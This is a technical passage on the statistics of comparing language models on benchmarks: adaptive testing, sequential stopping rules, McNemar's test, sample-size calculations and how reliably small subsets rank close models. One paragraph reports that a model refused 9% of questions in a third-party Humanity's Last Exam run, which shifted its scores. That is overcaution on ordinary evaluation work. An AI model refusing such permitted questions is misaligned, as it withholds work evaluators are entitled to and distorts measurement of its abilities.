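Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to models still in training. They tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six models on six benchmarks, using question values estimated from 102 other models. They called the method Fluid Benchmarking and judged it mainly by two measures:

- Rank distance is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same capability.
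- Variation is how much a model's score moves up and down during training, relative to its overall rise.

Lower is better for both.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 100 questions | Variation, 10 questions | Variation, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| IRT ability from random questions | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
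| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, replacing accuracy with ability produces most of the improvement in rank distance, while choosing the questions adaptively produces most of the reduction in variation. Adaptive selection also avoids flawed questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. When Hofmann and colleagues drew 100 MMLU questions at random, an average of 0.75 were mislabeled, compared with 0.01 when they chose the questions adaptively.

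These results are a good reason to use adaptive tests to track a model's progress during training, but they don't show how accurately such a test estimates the full-benchmark score.

### Converting ability back to accuracy

Adaptive testing keeps choosing questions that the model has about an even chance of answering correctly. If there are enough questions to choose from, strong and weak models both score around 50%, so a model's raw accuracy on the chosen questions does not estimate its full-benchmark score.

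The evaluator can estimate the full score with the IRT prediction from the previous section, which counts each unasked question as the model's probability of answering it correctly. In the three-round example, the model solved K and M and failed N. With an ability of 1.00, it has a 98% chance of answering J correctly and a 73% chance for L. Its predicted score is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.98 + 0.73)/5, or 74%, compared with 67% on the three questions it was asked.

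*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this conversion with question values from more than 3,000 models. The table compares adaptively chosen questions with 100 random questions, both scored by this conversion.

| Benchmark | Adaptive questions, on average | Average error, in points | Average error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
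| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The adaptive tests were about as accurate with 30% to 59% fewer questions. When Li and colleagues stopped the WinoGrande test after an average of 32 questions instead of 70, the error rose only from 4.8 to 5.0 points. Most of that error must therefore come from the conversion, so more questions would barely reduce it.

The safety benchmarks show a similar limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted full scores from both adaptive tests and random subsets, using a curve fitted to the reference models' abilities and short-test scores. With ten questions, the adaptive tests had 18% to 34% lower errors than random subsets on three of the eight benchmarks. With 25 questions, the advantage on these three shrank to between 4% and 21%. By 50 questions, random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight. Adaptive selection is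 therefore most useful for estimating a score on a single benchmark when the evaluator can ask only a few dozen questions.

Adaptive tests also have trouble when the target model is stronger than all the reference models. The test quickly moves to questions that no reference model solved, and IRT can't rank these by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly updating the question values with results from new models.

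### Uneven but known selection probabilities

Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) also chooses questions during the test, but its estimate stays correct on average even if the predictions from earlier models are wrong. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, designed it to work as follows:

1. Use earlier models' results to predict the target's chance of success on every question.
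2. Give each question a probability of selection. This is higher if the prediction is uncertain or if the answer would improve the other predictions, and it never falls below a small minimum.
3. Draw one question with these probabilities, ask it, and update the predictions.
4. Calculate an estimate of the full score from that one answer:

   estimate = average prediction + (result − prediction) / (N × probability of selection)

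5. Repeat for a fixed number of questions and average the estimates.

N is the number of questions in the benchmark. Dividing by the probability corrects for the uneven selection. A question that is twice as likely to be selected counts half as much each time, so every question has the same influence on average. The corrected estimator in the previous section uses the same idea, but it requires every question to have an equal chance of being selected.

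Suppose the average prediction is 60% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. FAQ draws a question with a predicted success rate of 50% and a selection probability of 1 in 500, twice the probability under uniform sampling. A correct answer gives an estimate of 60% + 50%/2 = 85%, and a wrong answer gives 60% − 50%/2 = 35%. If FAQ draws a question with a predicted success rate of 90% and a selection probability of 1 in 2,000, half the uniform probability, a wrong answer gives 60% − 90%/0.5 = −120%. Such values are harmless if they are rare and the evaluator averages many estimates, but they are the reason FAQ needs a minimum selection probability.

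Wu and colleagues sorted 4,400 leaderboard models by release date, fitted FAQ to the older half and tested it on the newer half. On MMLU-Pro, FAQ's 95% interval from 1,500 questions was as narrow as the interval from about 7,500 uniformly sampled questions. The intervals contained the full-benchmark score close to 95% of the time, for older and newer models and for weak and strong ones.

The saving over a plain average is probably smaller. Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, although the actual number varies by chance. For a model with 40% accuracy, this makes the variance two thirds larger than that of a plain average, so a fivefold saving would become a threefold one. FAQ also depends on a large archive of earlier results. With only 0.1% of them available, it had a small advantage at most budgets and none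 at the two largest. When it had no earlier results for the benchmark and used predictions transferred from another one, uniform sampling needed at most 1.32 times as many questions to match it.

### Why repeated checks produce false findings

FAQ's interval, like the ordinary intervals and tests in earlier sections, is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance. An evaluator who checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as a difference is significant is more likely to report a false finding, because each check is another chance for one to occur.

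If two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% level gives a significant result 5% of the time. This rises to 8% with two equally spaced checks and 14% with five. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a comparison of two equal groups with a check after every ten observations per group, up to 1,000. Stopping at the first significant result produced a false finding in 37.6% of the simulations, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. With unlimited data, the rate can reach 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

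An evaluator who plans the checks in advance can solve the problem by using a stricter threshold at each one. With five equally spaced checks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each check keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Statisticians call this a group sequential test.

### Intervals that are valid at all times

An evaluator who wants to check at any moment needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size simultaneously. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple one for scores between 0 and 1. After n questions, the interval extends this far to each side of the average:

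√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

Here δₙ is the share of the allowed 5% error assigned to sample size n. The shares for all possible sample sizes add up to 5%, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most 5%.

| Questions | Ordinary 95% margin at 50% accuracy, in points | Margin valid at all times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

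The simple formula gives an unnecessarily wide margin because it reserves part of the 5% error probability for a check after every question. If the evaluator checks only after every 100 questions and divides the 5% among those checks, the margin at 1,000 questions falls to 6.6 points.

More efficient methods treat the comparison as a series of bets. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) uses this approach to compare several models. In a simplified version with two models, the evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and, on each question, bets half of it that model A will do better than model B. The money grows by half if only A solves the question, shrinks by half if only B does, and stays the same if both get the same result. If A is no better than B, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most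 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every question and declare A better once the money reaches 20 units.

This protection makes it harder to detect real differences. If only A solves each of the first eight questions, the money is still only 17.1 units after seven questions and reaches 25.6 after the eighth. An ordinary one-sided test would find A significantly better after five such questions. In the simulation of 100 checks, a betting method kept false findings to about 2%, but by 200 observations per group it had detected a real difference in only 21% of cases. That difference was equivalent to about 10 points for models near 50% accuracy. An ordinary test planned for 200 observations per group would detect it 52% of the time.

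*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines betting methods with FAQ's predictions so that an evaluator can stop an adaptive test at any time. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, drawing questions uniformly sometimes did better than choosing them adaptively. Very uneven selection probabilities force smaller bets, which can cancel the benefit of asking more informative questions.

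### Stopping rules and how much they save

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, list several conditions for ending a test:

- One model is significantly better than the other.
- The difference is too small to matter.
- The interval around a model's score is narrow enough.
- The score is clearly above or below a required level.
- A useful difference has become unlikely.
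- More questions would hardly improve the precision.

They tried such rules, using a group sequential test, on results from 206 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They skipped 80% of the roughly 14,400 questions by stopping once the 95% interval was within 2.5 points of the score.

That saving is relative to running the full benchmark. An evaluator who needs a 2.5-point margin could calculate the required number of questions beforehand, without any checks along the way. For a plain average at 70% accuracy, it is about 1,300, fewer than the 2,900 or so that the stopping rule used. (Arviv and colleagues' score gives six datasets equal weight, so it needs more questions than a plain average.)

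Stopping rules are more useful for comparisons, because nobody knows the size of the difference in advance. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, the rule usually let the evaluator skip at least 60% of the questions if the models were more than 2 points apart. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart usually needed the whole benchmark. If the evaluator was willing to treat models within 2 points of each other as equal, testing also stopped early when the two models were nearly identical.

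Combining stopping rules reduces the number of questions needed to screen many models. Arviv and colleagues dropped models that scored below 60 and tested the rest until their intervals were within 2 points of the score. This took 30% of the full number of questions, compared with 50% without the cutoff.

They did not correct for comparing many pairs at once, which makes false findings more likely. Kuang and Xia's method handles this problem when the goal is to find the best few models. It starts with every possible top group, rules out groups as evidence builds up against them, and stops testing a model once it is clear whether that model belongs in the top group. To find the top five of 15 models on six benchmarks, it needed 36% to 38% fewer answers than an earlier method that also stopped testing models once their place was settled.

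An evaluator with no earlier results can also stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian method for deciding during the run whether there is enough data. The method doesn't require knowing how hard the questions are.

Every rule that treats the questions asked so far as a random sample requires asking the questions in random order. If a benchmark's file begins with its easy questions, stopping early gives a score that is too high, even if the evaluator has adjusted the thresholds carefully.

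### What adaptive tests and early stopping cost

An adaptive test uses each answer to choose the next question, so the questions must run one at a time. Fifty half-hour agent tasks take 25 hours in sequence, but half an hour in parallel. Choosing questions in batches shortens the test but makes the targeting less precise. Arviv and colleagues' stopping rule checks the results after every 100 questions, so the questions within a batch can run in parallel.

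Adaptive tests also give different questions to different models. In Li and colleagues' tests, the overlap between two models' questions averaged 11% to 23%. The evaluator therefore loses most of the precision that comes from comparing models on the same questions and must rely on the IRT model to put the models' scores on one scale. Ling and colleagues advise keeping a complete log of which questions each model received, because nobody can reproduce the result without it.

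Stopping as soon as one model is significantly ahead tends to exaggerate its lead, because the test is most likely to end when that model has been lucky. The stated error rate for deciding which model is better still holds, but the evaluator should adjust the estimated difference or measure it again on new questions.

Stopping early saves the least when two models have similar accuracy, which is when evaluators most want a reliable answer. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions under any stopping rule.

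## Testing a difference of a few points between two models

People often compare two models by checking whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the intervals don't overlap, but it may still be significant if they do.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) lists the ten best models on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The eighth, ultiima-72B-v1.5, scored 60.5% (interval 59.7% to 61.4%), and the ninth, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 59.7% (interval 58.8% to 60.6%). The intervals overlap by about half their length, yet the correct test gives a p-value of 0.007. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

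Requiring that the two models' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test, even when the models answer separate sets of questions. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error of their difference is √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points. A difference of 2.8 points is therefore significant, but the intervals overlap until the difference reaches 3.9 points.

When both models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. Each model's confidence interval includes this variation in difficulty, so comparing the two intervals makes the gap look more uncertain than it is.

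Some charts make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) points out that error bars of one standard error make the uncertainty look about half as large as 95% intervals do. If two such bars just touch and the models answered separate questions, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16.

### The variance of a paired difference

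In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts model B's result from model A's on each question. The difference is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both get the same result. The average of these differences is the gap between the two scores.

The variance of a difference between any two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. A model with accuracy p has a variance of p(1 − p) per question. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, the variance of the per-question difference is

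σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models is σ/√n, where n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation of the per-question difference in score. If both accuracies are close to p, σ² is about 2(1 − ρ)p(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same question. Compared with using separate questions for each model, using the same questions halves the variance if ρ is 0.5 and doesn't change it if ρ is zero.

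An evaluator with question-level results can calculate σ² by counting disagreements, without using the correlation. The squared difference between the two models' scores on a question is 1 when exactly one model is right and 0 otherwise, so σ² equals the share of questions on which the models disagree, minus the square of the accuracy gap.

The correlation is usually positive because models tend to miss the same questions. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks σ² is close to p(1 − p), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the gap is then about the same as that of one model's score. This rule is useful when a developer publishes only total scores, but individual pairs can be far from it. Among neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten, the correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.99.

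### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong answers, the standard paired test is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. Kotawala's figures for the eighth and ninth models give this table:

| | Qwen2.5-72B right | Qwen2.5-72B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ultiima-72B-v1.5 right | 6,497 | 787 |
| ultiima-72B-v1.5 wrong | 684 | 4,064 |

The test uses only the 1,471 questions on which the models disagreed. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either one. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

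(787 − 684)² / (787 + 684) = 7.2

For equally good models, this number exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the difference is significant. The gap is 0.86 points with a standard error of 0.32, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.5 points. If the same two scores had come from separate sets of 12,032 questions, the standard error would be 0.63 and the p-value about 0.18.

When the models disagree on fewer than about 25 questions, the evaluator should use the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly. The two versions can give slightly different p-values even in large samples. On HellaSwag, gemma-7b alone was right on 295 questions and Llama-3-8B alone on 249. The p-value is 0.049 with the usual version and 0.054 with the exact one. The evidence is weak either way, and an evaluator should choose the version before seeing the result.

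Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used a one-sided exact test to check whether methods for running models more efficiently make them less accurate. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy over 25,282 questions fell by 0.79 points when they stored some of its intermediate results in a less precise number format. This drop is about four standard errors in a paired comparison, but less than two if we treat the scores as independent.

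Questions on which the models agree don't affect McNemar's test, so an evaluator can save money by leaving out questions that are unlikely to produce a disagreement. Kübler and colleagues ran the original Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro with a little randomness, and its result was the same every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions included 86% of the disagreements between the original and one cheaper version, and 89% of those between the original and another. This shortcut suits versions of the same model, but two unrelated models could well disagree on a question that one of them always gets right. Accuracy on the remaining questions also isn't a reliable estimate of the full-benchmark score.

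McNemar's test requires each model's result on every question. The ICLR blog post on GSM-Symbolic had to use unpaired tests for individual models because the original paper reported only totals. Evaluators who have these per-question results can use *evalci*, a Python library by Chandrahas (2026), instead of writing their own code. It covers paired tests, clustered errors and the calculation of how many questions a comparison needs.

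### How many questions a difference needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% significance level.

A gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true one, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The true gap δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.80 × σ/√N and solving for the number of questions gives

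N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Suppose two models have accuracies of 72% and 70% and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Then σ² = 0.2016 + 0.2100 − 0.2058 = 0.2058, and N* = 7.84 × 0.2058 / 0.02², which is about 4,000 shared questions. With accuracies of 75% and 70% and the same correlation, σ² is 0.1991 and N* is about 625.

If the models with 72% and 70% accuracy answer separate questions, σ² is 0.4116 and each model needs about 8,100 questions. The next table extends the calculation to other gaps and to a correlation of 0.8, which is more typical of closely related models. The weaker model is 70% accurate in every row.

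| True gap, in points | Separate questions, per model | Shared questions, correlation 0.5 | Shared questions, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,600 | 16,300 | 6,500 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 710 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 625 | 250 |

Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of real models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. In 1,000 random draws of N* questions for each pair, McNemar's test was significant 80% to 83% of the time.

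Much smaller tests rarely detect a gap of a few points. With 100 shared questions and a correlation of 0.5, a true gap of 2 points produces a significant result only about 7% of the time. The observed gap must be at least about 9 points to be significant, so any significant result overstates the true gap more than fourfold.

The formula also gives the smallest gap that a fixed benchmark can detect with 80% power. For models near 70% accuracy with a correlation of 0.5, this gap is about 9 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 6 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro.

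### Repeated answers in a comparison

Pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty between questions but not the randomness in each model's answers. That randomness therefore makes up a larger share of the error in a paired comparison than in a single score, so asking each question several times helps more.

To calculate the effect, Miller splits σ² into parts:

σ² = ω² + s_A²/K_A + s_B²/K_B

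Here ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' true success rates, s² is the average variance of a model's answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. Suppose both models' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12, and s² is 1/6 for each model. With 198 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten.

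Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 points for this example because of a slip that sets ω² to 1/9. The same slip affects Miller's estimate that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions when answers have no randomness. The correct number is about 730.

Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to the paired error than differences between questions do. In one example on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two versions of a model in training was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging each version's results over five successive training checkpoints.

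Agent benchmarks have few tasks, so repeated runs are often the only way to make a comparison more precise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points between two single runs may be pure chance.

### A calculator mistake that halves the required number

A sample-size calculator may work only for two models that answer different questions. If the models answer the same questions, an evaluator can multiply the calculator's result by 1 − ρ, provided that result accounts for both models' variances. If it accounts for only one, the product is half the number of questions needed.

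In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.3. A formula that uses only one model's variance gives 736 questions, and multiplying by 0.7 to account for the correlation reduces this to 515. The correct number is 1,028, about twice as many. With only half the required questions, the test has a power of about 50% instead of 80%.

For accuracies of 65% and 60%, a sample-size calculator should give about 1,470 questions per model if the models answer separate questions. An answer near 736 means that one model's variance is missing. Kotawala doesn't claim that published evaluations have made this mistake. The safest course is to calculate σ² for the paired difference directly.

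### Leaderboard gaps that fall short

Kotawala applied the 80% standard to two sets of published results. One covered five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gives 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the benchmark had fewer questions than N* for the observed gap. Those 11 included all seven comparisons with a gap of 2 points or less, four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points, and none of the 23 with a larger gap.

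The other set was the MMLU-Pro top ten, where Kotawala compared each model with the next one down:

| Ranks | Gap, in points | Correlation | p-value | Questions needed | Questions needed, grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | below 0.001 | 1,700 | 2,300 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 780 | 780 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 34,000 | 41,000 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | below 0.001 | 430 | 13,600 |
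| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | below 0.001 | 5,800 | 39,000 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | below 0.001 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 13,100 | 24,600 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 314,000 | 1.1 million |

Four of the nine pairs need more than the benchmark's 12,032 questions. The number needed depends on how correlated the two models' results are, as well as on the size of the gap. The top two models are 1.2 points apart and need 1,700 questions, while the fifth and sixth are 1.9 points apart but need 5,800, because their results are much less correlated.

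A difference can fall short of this standard and still be statistically significant, because the standard requires an observed gap of 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The difference between the eighth and ninth models, for example, is significant but narrowly misses the standard. The required numbers are rough, since they treat the observed gap as the true one. For the sixth and seventh models, the gap is so close to zero that "2.7 million" only means that the benchmark is far too small.

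When Kotawala grouped the questions by MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the number of pairs that fell short rose from four to six. The largest change was for the fourth and fifth models, whose 6.6-point gap comes mainly from a few subjects. The questions within a subject are therefore far from independent evidence about which model is better overall. The grouped figures apply to a test with newly chosen subjects, but on MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects, the fourth model is clearly better than the fifth.

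### Comparing many models at once

If an evaluator compares every pair among ten equally good models, there are 45 tests, and at the 5% level we would expect about two to be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 5%, but each test needs more questions to keep its power. For models with accuracies of 72% and 70% and a correlation of 0.5:

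| Comparisons | Threshold for the p-value | Shared questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4,000 |
| 9 (each of ten models with the next) | 0.0056 | 6,700 |
| 45 (every pair of ten models) | 0.0011 | 8,700 |

Correcting for 40 comparisons raised the number that fell short in Kotawala's first set from 11 to 14. In the MMLU-Pro top ten, the number stayed at four of nine.

Large differences remain significant after the correction. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, compares six models on 268 questions. Six models form 15 pairs, so the corrected threshold is 0.0033. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Gemini Flash scored 18.4%, which was not significantly different from Opus's score even without a correction (p = 0.24).

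*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used 720 McNemar tests to look for changes in models' MMLU accuracy between personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant type. Five were significant, and two remained so after a Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. At the 5% level, 720 tests can produce up to 36 false findings on average, so a reader needs to know how many tests were run to judge whether the five are evidence of bias.

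Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction should cover every comparison that the evaluator would have reported if it had been significant. A developer who planned to compare one new model with its predecessor on one benchmark does not need to correct the p-value.

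To compare two models on several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling the questions that only one model answers correctly into a single McNemar test, which works best when one model is slightly worse on every benchmark. They add a test based on the largest drop on any benchmark, and another that combines the benchmarks' p-values. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.1 points overall, and the pooled test did not detect a decline (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test did (p = 0.014). Reporting a decline whenever any of the three tests is significant at 5% can raise the false-positive rate to as much as 15%.

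### Differences caused by prompts, tools or graders

A significant result means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The gap may still come from differences in how the models were tested rather than in their capability. ICLR's *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware, the test environment, the evaluation procedure and the use of models as judges among the sources of variation. Adding questions doesn't remove a consistent error of this kind. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of one model's answers, the resulting gap will be significant on a large enough benchmark.

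Kübler and colleagues ran into two such errors. A compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, and the p-value was effectively zero. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the compressed model in different software, which suggests a bug in the first program. The original 70B model also scored close to zero on a set of hard mathematics problems because the grading code failed to read its answers correctly.

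Smaller technical changes had little effect on the overall score. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B with identical settings switched 1.3% of its answers between right and wrong, and using different hardware or software switched up to 2.8%. These switches mostly canceled out, so the overall score moved by no more than 0.14 points, although a different type of chip raised the score on one benchmark by 0.5 points.

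Published scores for the same leading model can differ by several points. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Anthropic reported 57.8% for Claude Fable 5, according to the software company Vellum, while Artificial Analysis measured 53%. With 2,500 questions, that gap is nearly five standard errors by Wang's rule, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Refusals may explain part of it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model refused 9% of the questions in the Artificial Analysis test, and its standing on several benchmarks depended on whether testers counted refusals as failures or let an older model answer instead.

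Tools can matter just as much. R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3% and GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line. But GPT-5.5 ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, so the comparison is between two combinations of model and software.

To limit these errors, the evaluator should test both models in the same way, then read some of the questions that only one model got right. If many of the failures are refusals, timeouts or answers the grader misread, the gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

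### Recent leading models a few points apart

The table applies the formula to published scores from the second half of 2026. Vellum quotes Anthropic's figures for Humanity's Last Exam, and MindStudio, another software company, reports those for Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI published the figures for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5.

| Benchmark | Higher score | Lower score | Gap, in points | Shared questions needed |
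|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% | 6.9 | 350 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Claude Fable 5.1, 60.9% | Claude Fable 5, 57.8% | 3.1 | 2,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | 2.1 | 4,400 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% | Claude Fable 5, 63.8% | 1.2 | 12,500 |

Humanity's Last Exam has enough questions to detect the difference between the two models without tools. The 95% interval for Fable 5.1's lead is 1.2 to 5.0 points, and the lead would be significant even if the two models' results were uncorrelated. It is unclear how much of the lead reflects better reasoning, since a change in how often the model refuses questions could also have raised its score. With tools, the interval is −0.7 to 3.1 points, so we can't tell from this benchmark which model is better.

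MindStudio writes that GPT-6 Astra "does win clearly" on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its lead of 2.1 points is too small for that conclusion unless the benchmark is very large or the testers repeated each task many times. With one attempt per task, the smallest difference that is significant under McNemar's exact test is six disagreements, all in favor of the same model. A 2.1-point lead equals six tasks only on a benchmark of about 286 tasks, and the benchmark would have to be larger if Fable 5.1 solved even one task that Astra failed. The original Terminal-Bench had fewer than 100 tasks, according to Wang, and on a benchmark of that size Astra's lead would amount to about two tasks.

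## How often small subsets rank close models correctly

Evaluators often run a subset only to find out which of two models is better, so the order matters more than either score. Most research on subsets reports the average error of the predicted scores, or how well the subset's ranking of many models agrees with the full benchmark's ranking. Both measures can look good even when the subset puts every pair of close models in the wrong order.

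Suppose 20 models form ten pairs. The models in each pair are 1 point apart, and the next pair starts 3 points higher. A subset scores the better model in each pair 1 point too low and the weaker one 1 point too high. The average error is 1 point, but the order is wrong in all ten pairs. The other 180 comparisons are in the right order. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of comparisons in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In this example, tau is (180 − 10)/190, or 0.89, which most readers would take to mean that the subset is reliable.

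Average error can also understate how well a subset ranks models, because an easy subset that raises both models' scores by the same amount doesn't change their order.

### The minimum detectable difference

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measure how far apart two models must be before a subset usually puts them in the right order:

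1. Calculate the gap between every two target models on the full benchmark, and group the pairs by gap in steps of half a point.
2. In each group, count how often the model with the higher full-benchmark score also scores higher on the subset.
3. Find the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time.

That gap is the subset's minimum detectable difference. The 80% comes from power analysis, but the requirement is much weaker than a significance test with 80% power, because the better model only has to score at least one question higher on the subset. A coin toss would pick the better model half the time.

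If the observed gap follows a bell curve, a subset ranks two models correctly 80% of the time when their true gap is 0.84 standard errors. McNemar's test needs a true gap of 2.80 standard errors for 80% power, so detecting the same gap takes (2.80/0.84)², or about 11, times as many questions. Ranking the models correctly 80% of the time may be enough for a developer choosing which of two versions to keep working on, but it isn't enough for announcing that one model is better than another.

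The minimum detectable difference also assumes that the full benchmark ranks two models correctly, even when the gap between their scores is too small to be statistically significant on the full benchmark.

### Results with 10 to 1,000 questions

Yauney and colleagues used public results on MMLU for 366 models, and on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard from a pool of 470. They compared six ways of choosing questions: simple random sampling, random sampling with equal numbers from each subject, sampling by how confident earlier models were, a method that picks varied questions, Anchor Points, and the IRT clustering from *tinyBenchmarks*. In each of 50 trials, they randomly chose half of the questions as candidates, and usually 300 reference models and 50 target models.

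With 10 questions, no method reliably ranked models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, or about 6 points on the other two benchmarks. Anchor Points did best, and most other methods did far worse. The table gives the minimum detectable difference in points.

| Benchmark and questions run | Random | *tinyBenchmarks* | Anchor Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 10 | 20 | 12.5 | 3 |
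| MMLU-Pro, 50 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The standard-error formula roughly predicts the results for random sampling. For two models with about 35% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, 100 questions give a standard error of 4.8 points, and 0.84 times that is 4.0. With 10 questions, random sampling does worse than the formula predicts, probably because many comparisons end in ties, which count as failures.

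Random sampling became competitive with the selection methods at about 250 questions on the three larger benchmarks and 200 on GPQA. At those sizes, all of the methods had a minimum detectable difference of 2 points or less. Adding reference models helped the selection methods less than running a few more questions did.

The results hardly changed when Yauney and colleagues compared the subset's ranking of the models with the ranking on the unused half of the questions. The minimum detectable difference rose by at most about half a point on the three larger benchmarks, so the results were not specific to the questions the subsets came from.

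### Why Anchor Points leads at 10 questions and trails at 1,000

Yauney and colleagues suspect that Anchor Points beats the other methods at 10 questions because it groups questions by models' confidence in the right answer, which suits ranking models. The method also scores a model by the probability it assigns to the correct option, so two models rarely tie. It therefore can't be used on a model whose developer doesn't reveal these probabilities.

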